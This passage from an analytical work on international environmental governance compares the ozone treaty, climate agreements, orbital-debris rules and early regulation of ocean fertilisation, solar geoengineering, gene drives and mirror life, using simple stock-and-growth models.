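But most of these conditions already existed in the early 1980s without leading to international limits. Other countries kept increasing their use of CFCs, and in about 1980 DuPont scaled back its research on substitutes because it saw no market for a more expensive product. It resumed the work in 1986, when regulation began to look likely. The 1987 cuts then guaranteed that customers would need something new, and companies competed to supply it. Substitutes were therefore partly a result of the agreement. The discovery of the ozone hole pushed governments and companies in the same direction at the same time, so its influence can't be fully separated from the treaty's.

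The American gains also cannot explain why poorer countries joined. China and India had little to gain from giving up a cheap chemical early, and their growing use could have offset much of other countries' cuts. They joined after the parties had created the Fund and while the trade bans were taking effect. The small number of producers also helped by making the bans enforceable, but production did not stay so concentrated. By 2013 small workshops in China could make or buy CFC-11 without their government detecting it.

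Methyl bromide offers a rough test, because it was harder to replace than CFCs but came under the same treaty. Farmers use it to kill pests in soil, and for some crops the alternatives worked less well or cost more. The United States, which had led on CFCs, was due to phase it out by 2005 but asked for an exemption for that year covering more than a third of its original use. Californian strawberry growers kept their exemption until 2016. Consumption still fell by stages, because the growers had to justify each request to the technical panel and the parties had to approve it. The voting rules and panels were the same as for CFCs, but the phase-out took about a decade longer than planned when the largest user had strong domestic reasons to delay. Favourable economics probably explains most of why rich countries gave up CFCs so quickly, and the design of the treaty explains more of how the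 controls spread to other countries.

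## Carbon dioxide and orbital debris, two stocks without binding global limits

The Montreal Protocol gives each member a falling limit on the chemicals it may produce and use. No treaty in operation sets such limits on carbon dioxide (CO2), the main gas that warms the climate, or on the dead satellites and fragments that circle the Earth. Both are stocks as defined by the equation at the start, and they have kept growing while governments and space agencies studied them.

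### Why warming follows the running total

Global temperature depends roughly on the total CO2 people have emitted, and hardly at all on when they emitted it. The IPCC, the international panel that assesses climate science, estimates that every 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2 adds about 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C.

The relationship is nearly linear because two effects almost cancel. As CO2 builds up in the air, each extra tonne traps less heat than the one before, since the gas already absorbs most of the radiation at its strongest wavelengths. But the oceans and forests take up a smaller share of each extra tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

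If emissions stopped, the oceans would keep absorbing CO2, which would cool the surface, but they would also absorb less heat, which would warm it. Temperatures would therefore probably stay about level for many decades. In the stock equation, warming behaves as if the decay rate were close to zero. Halving emissions slows warming, and only net zero, when people remove as much CO2 as they emit, stops it.

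A carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen level. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* puts the budget for 1.5°C above pre-industrial temperatures at 150 billion tonnes. Emissions in 2026 will be about 43.3 billion tonnes, so at the current rate the budget will last about three and a half years. If emissions instead fell in a straight line, they would have to reach zero in about seven years to stay within the budget.

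The Global Carbon Project's carbon dioxide budgets for January 2026 were 170 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. Both steps add about 177 billion tonnes per tenth of a degree, as expected if warming rises in a straight line with cumulative emissions. The IPCC's figure implies 222 billion tonnes per tenth of a degree. The project's budgets are tighter mainly because they leave room for methane and other warming gases.

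The remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C is uncertain. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) gives 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026 for an even chance of staying below the limit, but only 30 billion for an 83 percent chance. The 130 billion was unchanged from a year earlier, although people had emitted about 42 billion tonnes in between, because scientists had revised their estimate of human-caused warming. A revision as large as a year's emissions moves the date of crossing 1.5°C by about a year and doesn't affect the need to reach net zero.

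Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) reprints a summary in which the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now calls a breach of 1.5°C unavoidable. In the best case that UNEP still considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C and returns to 1.5°C by 2100. That would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of CO2 from the air this century, or more than 4 billion a year. New forests already absorb nearly 2 billion tonnes a year, though fires and logging can release it again. Newer methods, such as machines that filter the air, remove only about 2 million tonnes a year. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, but it would not remove the CO2.

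Returning to 1.5°C after exceeding it would not reverse all the damage. UNEP warns that each extra fraction of a degree and each extra year above 1.5°C raises the risk of irreversible changes in ice sheets, permafrost, ocean currents and coral reefs.

### How the IPCC works

The World Meteorological Organization and UNEP created the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has 195 member governments, in 1988. The panel assesses published research and does none of its own. Every five to seven years, several hundred unpaid scientists write the assessment in three groups, which cover the physical climate, the effects of warming, and ways to reduce emissions. Outside experts comment on the first draft, and both experts and governments comment on the second. The scientists must answer every comment in writing, and they received about 78,000 comments on the 2021 report on the physical climate.

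Governments then meet for about a week to approve the summary for policymakers, the part most officials read. The chair puts each sentence on a screen, delegates propose changes, and the meeting moves on when nobody objects. The authors sit in the room and can reject wording that their chapters don't support. Governments accept the long chapters as a whole, without editing them.

This procedure gives every government a chance to weaken the text, but a minister cannot easily dismiss a summary that the ministry's own delegates approved sentence by sentence. The authors' right to refuse changes probably keeps false statements out, but it does less to prevent omissions. In 2014, governments removed figures showing emissions by country income group from the summary on reducing emissions, though the material stayed in the longer report. The delegates largely accepted the physics, but they could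 not agree on information that might help someone decide who should cut emissions.

The consensus rule also lets governments delay the panel's work. In October 2025, after nearly two years of argument, they still could not agree on when to publish the next main reports. Many wanted them in time for the 2028 review under the Paris Agreement, while others, including India and Saudi Arabia, said that schedule was too rushed. The panel is nonetheless the usual model for scientific bodies in other fields, including the UN's scientific panel on AI.

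### Paris: self-set targets and gentle review

The IPCC is not allowed to recommend policies, so decisions about emissions are left to the climate treaties. The first attempt at binding limits, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, set targets only for industrialised countries. A country that missed its target had to make up the excess, plus 30 percent, in the next period. The United States never ratified the protocol. Canada, which was far above its limit, announced in December 2011 that it was leaving and so avoided the penalty.

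The negotiators of the Paris Agreement of 2015 gave up on assigned limits in order to include everyone. The agreement has a common goal, to hold warming well below 2°C and try to limit it to 1.5°C, and a cycle of procedures:

- Every five years, each country submits a target that it has chosen itself, called a nationally determined contribution. Each new target should go further than the last. Countries must take measures aimed at meeting their targets, but the treaty does not oblige them to succeed.
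- Every two years, each country reports its emissions and its progress. The first of these reports were due at the end of 2024, and the poorest countries and small islands have more leeway.
- International experts review the reports and point out gaps. The rules require them to respect national sovereignty and forbid them to judge whether a target is adequate.
- Every five years, all the countries together assess their collective progress. The first such stocktake, in 2023, called for a transition away from fossil fuels but gave no country a share of the work.

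A compliance committee of 12 experts oversees these duties. It can open a case on its own initiative if a country fails to submit a target or a required report. It can then talk to the government, suggest a plan or publish a finding that the document is missing. It cannot impose penalties or act against a country for setting a weak target or missing its target. The ozone treaty's Implementation Committee is also mild with governments that cannot comply, but it is backed by a fund and the threat of trade restrictions.

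Independent scientists can check the world total of CO2 better than they can check national figures. The concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere will average 427.7 parts per million in 2026, 54 percent above the pre-industrial level. Finding one country's contribution in the air is much harder than it was for CFC-11, the banned gas traced to eastern China, because plants, soils and oceans also release and absorb enormous amounts of CO2. National reports therefore rely mainly on records of how much coal, oil and gas people burn. Those records are fairly reliable in most large economies, since companies sell the fuel and governments tax it. Figures for forests and farmland are much less certain.

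### Pledges against emissions

Total greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024, counting each gas as the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) compares the cuts governments have promised with those the 1.5°C path now requires, and UNEP's own summary also includes the path for staying below 2°C.

| Change from 2025 emissions | By 2030 | By 2035 |
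|---|---|---|
| If countries fully carry out their new pledges | −5 to −8% | −11 to −15% |
| Needed to stay below 2°C | −11% | −24% |
| Needed to return to 1.5°C by 2100 | −18% | −45% |

Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

Penalties for missing targets under the Paris Agreement would probably do little to limit warming, because the targets themselves are too weak. Governments that faced a penalty might also choose even weaker ones. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies and 2.6°C if governments meet all their targets for 2030 and 2035, a difference of only about a tenth of a degree. The projection falls to 2.1°C if countries also keep their long-term promises, such as reaching net zero by mid-century,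 but few governments have adopted the policies this would take.

The Paris Agreement may still have slowed the growth of emissions. They rose by 1.7 percent a year between 1990 and 2015 and by 0.8 percent a year afterwards, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have had an effect. Solar and wind power also spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts of 2015. Some of that growth is due to policy, particularly subsidies in Germany and China that began well before Paris, so the treaty's share is hard to isolate. Fossil CO2 emissions will fall by about 0.4 percent in 2026, but according to the Global Carbon Project the decline comes partly from the oil shock of the war with Iran, and emissions from land use have risen by more.

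### A court opinion and an American exit

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, issued a unanimous advisory opinion on states' obligations to one another over climate change. The UN General Assembly had requested it after a campaign by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The judges held that each country's target under the Paris Agreement must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that together the targets must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. They also held that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty, requires them to take serious care to prevent significant harm to the climate.

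A state that fails to meet this duty, for example by licensing new oil fields or subsidising fossil fuels, may be committing a wrongful act. It might then have to stop, and to pay compensation if the injured country can show a sufficiently direct link between the act and the damage. The court thought this link would be difficult but possible to prove, even though many states contribute to warming.

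The advisory opinion is not binding, and its main effect will probably come through national courts, whose judges can cite it against their own governments. The court set out a general duty of care, which lawyers can argue about case by case, but did not calculate any country's share of the carbon budget.

President Trump ordered the United States out of the Paris Agreement on his first day back in office, and the withdrawal took effect in January 2026. The country had also left in 2020, but President Biden reversed that exit within months. That same January, Trump directed the government to leave the IPCC and the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of Kyoto and Paris. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) estimates that the Paris withdrawal cancels about 0.1°C of the improvement in its warming projections.

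Leaving the treaties ends American reporting duties, but under the court's reasoning the customary duty to prevent harm remains. That duty is hard to enforce because the United States does not accept the court's general jurisdiction. American fossil emissions will nonetheless fall by about 1.3 percent in 2026, mainly because power companies are burning less coal. In any one year, fuel prices and the weather can affect emissions more than treaty membership does. The withdrawal probably does more harm over decades, because other governments may promise less if the largest historical emitter makes no commitments.

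### How debris multiplies

Unlike CO2, orbital debris can produce more of itself. Objects in low orbit, up to 2,000 km above the ground, typically collide at about 10 km a second, and at that speed a fragment 10 cm across can shatter a satellite. Each collision creates fragments that can cause further collisions. Donald Kessler, a NASA scientist, and a colleague described this chain reaction, now called the Kessler syndrome, in 1978.

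A simple equation captures the mechanism:

dN/dt = L − aN + cN²

N is the number of objects in orbit, and dN/dt is how fast that number changes. L is the number of new objects people add each year, and a is the fraction of objects that fall back to Earth each year as traces of air slow them down. The first two terms repeat the stock equation. The last term, for collisions, contains N² because the number of pairs that might collide grows with the square of the number of objects, so twice as many objects produce four times as many new fragments.

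Suppose that 2 percent of objects fall each year and that c is one in a million. These round numbers are only for illustration. Without any launches, the yearly changes would be:

| Objects in orbit | Fall back | Collisions add | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 100 | −100 |
| 20,000 | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| 25,000 | 500 | 625 | +125 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 | +1,500 |

The threshold is a/c, here 20,000 objects. If people stop adding objects while the population is below this threshold, it slowly declines, but above the threshold it grows even without new launches. This growth starts slowly and accelerates. A population of 25,000 would take about 55 years to double, but only 14 more to double again.

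Launches lower the threshold. If people add 75 objects a year, a population that starts below 15,000 settles at 5,000, and one that starts above 15,000 grows without limit. If they add more than 100 a year, no stable level exists, and the population grows without limit from any starting size.

In reality the threshold depends on altitude. Air drag usually clears an object at 500 km within years or a few decades, but takes a century or more at 800 km and many centuries above 1,000 km. A high orbit can therefore be past its threshold while a lower, busier one is not. Object size also matters, since a collision between two spent rocket stages produces far more fragments than one between two small satellites. The equation treats all objects alike, although working satellites can often steer out of the way.

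The NASA scientists Liou and Johnson (2006) tested the idea with a detailed simulation in *Risks in Space from Orbiting Debris*. They assumed that all launches had ended in December 2004. The number of objects larger than 10 cm in low orbit stayed roughly constant until about 2055, as new fragments replaced those that fell, and then began to rise. Most of the destructive collisions happened between 900 and 1,000 km. That region had therefore already passed the threshold, and ending all spaceflight would not have stopped the growth.

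Their assumption was optimistic, and the amount of debris in orbit soon grew beyond their starting point. In 2007 China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test, creating more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. In 2009 a dead Russian satellite hit a working American one, adding about 2,000 more. Debris is mostly a cumulative risk, but a single deliberate act can add as much of it as years of ordinary carelessness.

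More recent simulations support Liou and Johnson's finding that debris in low orbit would grow even without further launches. ESA (2026), the European Space Agency's yearly survey of the space environment, reports the same result. Inactive objects account for 95 percent or more of the risk the agency calculates, and spent rocket stages alone for 65 percent. In the May edition, the risk index for a continuation of current behaviour was four times the level that the agency treats as sustainable. In September, ESA (2026) reported that the long-term effect of current activity had become about ten times worse in a single year. The agency attributes this mainly to growth in traffic, with more than 4,000 satellites and other payloads launched in 2025. It was also improving its model between the two editions, so some of the increase may not reflect a change in orbit.

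ESA concludes that someone will have to remove large objects from orbit to stop the growth in debris. Removal is expensive. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a dead satellite also remains under the jurisdiction of the state that registered it, so one country cannot lawfully collect another's debris without permission. Many of the most dangerous rocket stages are Soviet or Russian. Military planners are suspicious of the technology because a machine that can seize a dead satellite could also seize a working one.

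### Guidelines and licences

The space agencies of the United States, Russia, Japan and Europe founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993, and nine others have joined since. Most later rules are based on its 2002 guidelines. Under these guidelines, operators should avoid releasing debris, prevent explosions by emptying fuel tanks and batteries, avoid collisions, and remove their spacecraft from low orbit within 25 years of the end of the mission. The guidelines are not binding under international law. In 2023 the European Space Agency shortened the limit to five years, but only for its own projects.

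Satellites are easier to observe than most things that oversight bodies supervise, because American and Russian radars and telescopes track them from the ground. The record of compliance is mixed:

- Among satellites in low orbit that have stopped working since 2020, between 86 and 99 percent of those under a tonne, depending on their size, were in orbits low enough for drag to remove them within 25 years.
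- The figure for satellites heavier than a tonne was only 57 percent.
- Over the past decade, the success rate among satellites that had to manoeuvre to comply ranged from 5 to 85 percent a year, with a rising trend. Under a five-year limit, the best year would have been about 65 percent.
- Operators now steer more than 65 percent of rocket stages back to Earth under control, compared with 10 percent a decade ago.

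The high figure for small satellites is weak evidence that operators follow the guidelines. Companies with large constellations, networks of many satellites that work together, often choose low orbits for commercial reasons, such as faster connections, and drag then removes the satellites from orbit. The manoeuvres are better evidence, because they use fuel that could have kept a satellite earning money. Operators that skip them free ride on the operators that perform them. ESA says that even the usual goal of 90 percent success will not reduce the amount of debris, and that the rate must come close to 100 percent.

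The UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space could in principle negotiate stricter rules, but it has more than 100 members and works by consensus. It took most of the 2010s to agree on 21 voluntary guidelines for the long-term use of space, and dropped seven others that lacked unanimous support. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly, which can act without consensus, called on states not to carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, with China and Russia voting against, but it is not binding.

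Victims of a collision cannot rely on compensation either. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a state must pay for damage in orbit only if it was at fault, and the victim must first establish whose fragment caused the damage. ESA reports that a growing number of tracked objects have no known origin.

That leaves national licensing as the only real enforcement. The Outer Space Treaty requires each state to authorise and supervise its own companies, and a regulator can make safe disposal a condition of the licence. In 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission adopted a five-year limit on how long satellites can stay in low orbit after their missions end. The rule also covers foreign operators that want to serve American customers, so the commission has some of the influence over foreign companies that aviation regulators get from controlling airspace. The commission imposed its first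 fine for debris in 2023, after the broadcaster Dish left an old satellite well short of the disposal orbit it had promised. Dish, which has yearly revenue in the billions, paid $150,000. A licence also binds only operators that need one from that country, and military satellites generally don't.

### Who gets how much

| | Carbon dioxide | Orbital debris |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | The IPCC, whose summaries 195 governments approve | A technical committee of 13 space agencies; ESA's own yearly report |
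| National reporting | Regular reports on emissions from all Paris members, with expert review | States register what they launch; no required reports on disposal |
| Common goal | Well below 2°C, and 1.5°C if possible | None that states have adopted |
| Limit for each country | Self-set targets | None |
| Enforcement | National law | National licences |

Better science and reporting have shown climate negotiators precisely how far they are from their goal, but have not led to an emissions limit for each country. This suggests that a scientific panel on orbital debris, modelled on the IPCC, would help less than it might seem. The physics of debris is already clear enough to justify stricter rules, and radar can detect most operators who ignore them.

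Carbon dioxide is much harder to limit than orbital debris. Nearly every economy burns fossil fuels, and any division of the remaining carbon budget creates large losers. China produces 32 percent of fossil emissions and has about 17 percent of the world's people. If countries divided the remaining 150 billion tonnes by current emissions, China would get 48 billion, and if they divided it by population, about 26 billion. A formula that counted past emissions would give the United States and much of Europe negative shares. Each rule has a respectable argument behind it, and each government can choose the one that suits it.

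Orbital debris resembles the ozone problem more than carbon dioxide does. A few countries conduct almost all launches, disposal adds modestly to the cost of a mission, and the companies that create debris are among those that collisions would hurt. Cost is therefore a weaker explanation for the lack of a binding limit on debris. Military rivalry, the consensus rule and the industry's rapid growth since the voluntary guidelines took shape probably explain more.

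ESA has proposed a threshold for total risk in low orbit and compares it to the 1.5°C goal. If governments adopted such a threshold, they would still have to divide the allowed risk among themselves. American companies operate most working satellites, so a cap based on current use would favour them, while China and India would want room for networks they have yet to build.

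## Technologies restricted before they are deployed

Governments let debris build up in orbit and must now restrain an industry that depends on launching more satellites. Restricting a technology is easier before anyone relies on it, but governments seldom agree on strong rules that early. *A theory of international technology regulation* (Rabitz, 2025) attributes this to two obstacles, one of which shrinks as the other grows.

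Governments don't know what a new technology will do or how profitable it will be, and at first only a few countries can use it. Those countries want freedom to exploit it, while the rest want protection or a share of the benefits, so governments settle for weak rules. As the technology spreads and its effects become clearer, a strong agreement becomes easier to reach, but lock-in also grows because companies, ministries and universities build their work around the technology. The early rules add to lock-in, since later negotiators tend to make the existing guidelines binding instead of writing better ones.

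Suppose the chance of agreeing on a strong rule starts at 10 percent and rises by 4 percentage points a year, while the share of the harm it could prevent starts at 100 percent and falls by 4 percentage points a year. Negotiators who make their one attempt immediately can expect to prevent 10 percent of the harm, and those who wait 20 years can expect to prevent 18 percent. The best time to try is year 11, when both figures are near 55 percent, but even then negotiators can expect to prevent only about 30 percent of the harm.

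Rabitz illustrates lock-in with the safety of nuclear power stations. Reactors now operate in 32 countries and their risks are better understood, but the main safety treaty, concluded in 1994 after the Chernobyl disaster, mostly turned voluntary standards into law and has weak rules on review. The theory fits less well with the binding treaties on compensation for nuclear accidents that states adopted in 1960 and 1963, when the industry was young. It is also impossible to observe whether states would have written stronger safety rules without lock-in.

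Four technologies that nobody yet uses on a large scale test the first half of the theory.

| | Main international rule | Legal force | How far anyone has gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ocean fertilisation | Research only (2008) | Not binding; a binding version is not in force | About a dozen research trials and one large unauthorised release |
| Solar geoengineering | None that may harm biodiversity, except small studies (2010) | Not binding | Small balloon releases |
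| Gene drives | Case-by-case conditions for release (2018) | Not binding | Tests on caged insects |
| Mirror life | None specific to it | – | No organism exists |

### Iron in the ocean

Phytoplankton, microscopic marine plants, absorb carbon dioxide, but a lack of iron slows their growth in some regions. Adding iron makes them bloom, and some of their carbon sinks when they die. Scientists don't know how much of it stays in the deep ocean, and a bloom can disrupt food webs or use up oxygen.

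Two treaties on dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the stricter London Protocol of 1996, cover ocean fertilisation. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, hosts both, and its *Marine geoengineering* describes how their rules developed. In 2008 the treaties' members decided that states should allow ocean fertilisation only for legitimate scientific research, and in 2010 they adopted a procedure for judging which projects qualify. A 2013 amendment to the protocol would make the restriction binding and let members extend it to other techniques.

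An amendment takes effect only after two-thirds of the protocol's members accept it, a rule that the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* sets out for an earlier change. The protocol has about 55 members, so the 2013 amendment needs about 37 acceptances. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the 1996 Protocol* lists nine, from Britain in 2016 to Croatia in May 2025. At the average pace since 2013, the rest would take about 40 more years. Rabitz's theory does not explain this delay well, because the members had already agreed on the text. Most of them probably saw no urgent need to ban something that hardly anyone was doing.

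The voluntary rule had already failed once. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company backed by an Indigenous village in western Canada, spread iron from a fishing boat to feed salmon and earn carbon credits. Estimates of the amount range from 100 to 120 tonnes. The site was more than 300 km west of the Haida Gwaii islands, outside Canada's territorial waters, according to Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?*

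ETC Group, a campaign organisation, made the release public that October; the treaty bodies had not discovered it. Satellites had photographed a bloom of about 10,000 square km, but blooms also occur naturally, so the images alone would not have proved that anyone had added iron. The organisers said that Canadian officials had known of the plan and had not stopped it (Jones, 2012, *Canadian government 'knew about sea fertilizing'*). Within weeks, the treaties' members expressed "grave concern" in a statement, *International concern over ocean fertilization received unanimous backing* (London Convention and London Protocol, 2012).

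Punishment was left to Canada, where investigators searched the company's offices. A court refused to set aside the search warrants, which left the company facing up to ten charges (The Canadian Press' *Company behind ocean fertilization experiment loses court bid to block charges*). Almost four years after the release, the government was still investigating, and a former director of the company wanted to try again off South America (iPolitics' *Canada still investigating Haida Gwaii ocean fertilizing; new experiment proposed in Chile* (2016)).

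National regulators also decide who may run a test. In May 2024, for example, a researcher at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts applied to the US Environmental Protection Agency for a permit to add alkaline material to seawater, another way of making the ocean absorb carbon dioxide (EPA's *LOC-NESS Wilkinson Basin Study Research Permit*). An operator could avoid such a regulator by loading a ship in a country outside the treaties and sailing under that country's flag.

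Despite these gaps, the non-binding rules seem to have discouraged almost everyone from running iron trials. Scientific American reported that such trials were taboo for more than a decade. Rabitz (2023), in *Technology and International Institutions*, assumes that broader and more binding rules generally work better, but here the long restraint came under a voluntary rule while the binding one awaited ratifications. The voluntary rule doesn't fully explain the restraint, because few buyers wanted carbon credits from the ocean and breaking the rule therefore offered little profit.

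The main loss from this restraint has been knowledge. *The case for ocean iron fertilization field trials* (Buesseler, Morris and colleagues, 2026) notes that earlier experiments were too short and small to show how long the carbon stays down or what happens to the ecosystem. It calls for trials of about 1,000 square km that last more than three to six months. A ban that allows research should have permitted such trials years ago, but in practice the stigma extended to scientists as well. Waiting is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime. In September 2026 researchers formed an international coalition to coordinate their work and share information (Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, *New international coalition establishes shared principles for responsible research*, 2026).

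Commercial interest is also returning. In 2025 the treaties' members noted the growing number of projects at sea, some of them private, and drew up a plan to win more ratifications (IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*). They are considering whether anyone should profit from an experiment. Rabitz already sees strong signs of lock-in around technologies that remove carbon dioxide from the air. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Marine Carbon Dioxide Removal Policy* (2026) proposes a new authority under the UN's law-of-the-sea treaty. A permanent regulator might supervise projects better than yearly meetings do, but states that have not ratified a short amendment seem unlikely to create such a regulator soon.

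### Reflecting sunlight

The most studied form of solar geoengineering is to spray fine, reflective particles into the stratosphere, as large volcanoes do. The eruption of Mount Pinatubo in 1991 cooled the world by about half a degree for a year or so. One estimate puts the cost at roughly $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling, which a single large country could afford. The state that wants the most cooling could therefore impose it on everyone. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem, the reverse of the free-riding problem.

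In the stock equation, the particles decay by more than half each year, while the warming from carbon dioxide effectively does not decay. If emissions continued, the particles would mask a growing amount of warming, and most of it would return soon after the spraying stopped. Suppose a programme masks 1°C, of which 0.8°C returns within ten years of stopping, while new emissions add 0.2°C. The world would then warm by 1°C in a decade, nearly four times the recent rate of about 0.27°C per decade.

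Researchers call this termination shock. Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that it is less likely than it sounds, because any of several countries could resume the spraying within months. Their argument is reassuring about a technical failure or an attack on one country's aircraft, but less so about a world war or a dispute in which some countries want the spraying to end.

No international body authorises experiments. In 2010, members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which every UN member except the United States has joined, agreed that no geoengineering that might affect biodiversity should take place until there was an adequate scientific basis and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small, controlled studies. The decision is not legally binding. The preamble to the 2013 ocean amendment, printed in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad, recalls that the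 decision "invited" countries to act. HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition of campaigners, overstates the decision's legal force by calling it a "de facto moratorium" on all geoengineering.

Attempts to go further have failed at the UN Environment Assembly. In 2019 Switzerland and several other countries proposed a scientific assessment of geoengineering, including its governance, but the United States and Saudi Arabia opposed it. In 2024 Switzerland proposed an expert group on solar geoengineering. African and some other developing countries feared the group would make the technology respectable and wanted an agreement not to use it, and Switzerland withdrew the proposal. Uncertainty and unequal capability made agreement difficult, as Rabitz's theory predicts, but governments also disagreed about whether studying the technology was itself dangerous.

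The field has meanwhile attracted public and private money. In 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, announced about £57 million for research that included small outdoor experiments. The same year Stardust Solutions, which is developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million from investors. Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits". Its launches in Mexico led the government there to announce a ban in 2023, and Florida outlawed geoengineering in 2025. In November 2026 researchers, advocates and funders met in Iceland, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

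Satellites would soon detect a programme large enough to cool the planet, since it would need millions of tonnes of material a year, but they would miss a balloon carrying a few kilograms. One such balloon would hardly affect the climate, but repeated launches could establish a company with customers and political supporters without any public decision.

In 2022 a group of academics led by the political scientist Frank Biermann proposed an international non-use agreement on solar geoengineering. Governments would promise not to deploy the technology, fund its development, permit outdoor experiments or grant patents on it. The group argues that no institution could fairly choose a temperature for the whole world, and that the prospect of cheap cooling would weaken efforts to cut emissions. Research would also create careers and companies that would benefit from deployment, which is the lock-in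 that Rabitz describes.

Supporters of supervised research reply that governments may one day face demands for rapid cooling and will need to know how it would affect rainfall and crops. In 2021, a committee of the US National Academies recommended a public research programme with rules on openness and outside review. A desperate government might go ahead even without knowing the effects, and a ban on public research could leave research to companies that publish only what suits them.

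The case for supervised research is stronger as long as the research stays small and public, because neither side can settle its claims about the risks without evidence. The non-use group is more convincing about patents and commercial launches, which create vested interests in deployment without necessarily adding much public knowledge. Governments could ban patents, commercial launches and deployment for a fixed period while allowing reviewed experiments, though they would eventually have to decide whether to renew the ban.

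Holding back on solar geoengineering has so far required few people to give up much, because nobody has a system ready to deploy. Some researchers, however, have lost planned work. Harvard cancelled a small balloon experiment in 2024, three years after Indigenous and environmental groups objected to a test flight in Sweden.

### Genes that spread themselves

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic element that nearly all the offspring inherit, because it copies itself from one chromosome to the matching one in the cells that make sperm and eggs. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it.

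Suppose that a drive starts on 1 percent of the relevant chromosomes, copies itself perfectly and does not affect survival. A sperm or egg then lacks the drive only if neither of the parent's two chromosomes had it. If animals mate at random, the share without the drive is therefore squared in each generation:

share without the drive after t generations = 0.99^(2^t)

The drive is on 47 percent of chromosomes after six generations, 92 percent after eight and more than 99 percent after nine. An ordinary gene with no advantage would stay near 1 percent. Real drives spread less smoothly, because copying sometimes fails, animals live in scattered groups, and some animals carry mutations that block the drive.

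Researchers hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, a disease that kills about 600,000 people a year. In 2018 a team at Imperial College London eliminated caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations, using a drive that made females sterile. Nobody is known to have released an engineered gene drive in the wild.

A gene drive probably could not be recalled after release, because nobody could catch every mosquito that carries it. Scientists might release a second drive to overwrite the first, but it would have to spread just as widely and would leave its own altered DNA behind. Some newer drives are meant to die out after a number of generations, or to spread only if released in large numbers. These could make a small trial possible, but they would also do less to reduce malaria across a continent.

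In 2018 the biodiversity convention's members rejected a moratorium on releasing organisms with engineered gene drives and set conditions instead. Under these conditions, governments should consider a release, even an experimental one, only after a scientific assessment of its risks and with measures in place to limit harm. Where appropriate, they should also seek the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected. In 2024 members of the convention's Cartagena Protocol, which covers genetically modified organisms, endorsed voluntary guidance on assessing gene drives. In 2025 governments and conservation groups in the International Union for Conservation of Nature narrowly rejected a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild organisms.

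Rabitz cites the biodiversity convention's weak decisions on synthetic biology, the redesign of living things, as evidence for the theory. A few industrialised countries and China dominate the research, and the United States has resisted international rules that would burden its companies. Gene drives fit this pattern less well, because some of the countries that could gain most from releasing them are poor African ones where malaria is common.

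The country where a release takes place decides whether to authorise it. The Cartagena Protocol requires an exporter to obtain the importing country's consent before the first shipment of modified organisms for release, but a neighbouring country cannot veto a release of mosquitoes that may later fly across the border. A government can also stop a project after its own regulators have approved a release. Burkina Faso did this in August 2025, just after a project had released modified mosquitoes without a gene drive.

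Scientists could detect a known gene drive by testing the DNA of wild insects, but only if someone was collecting them in the right place, and by then the drive might be impossible to recall. The rules have caused little delay so far, since researchers are still preparing their mosquitoes for field trials. Delay could do much more harm once a drive is ready. If the drive could prevent even a tenth of malaria deaths, each year of delay would result in about 60,000 preventable deaths.

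### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth uses mostly left-handed amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, and when researchers first warned about the risk, they thought building one was at least a decade away.

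In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against building mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. Some had worked towards a mirror cell, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that work. The group feared that human, animal and plant immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack them. The bacteria might then spread through the environment and infect many species, with no way to remove them.

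Some other scientists think the danger is overstated, because mirror bacteria might not find enough food they can use. The paper that raised the warning examined this objection and concluded that some mirror bacteria could probably survive. No one can test this directly without making the organism. The possible loss is so much larger than the known benefit that the paper's advice seems right even if it overestimates the chance of survival.

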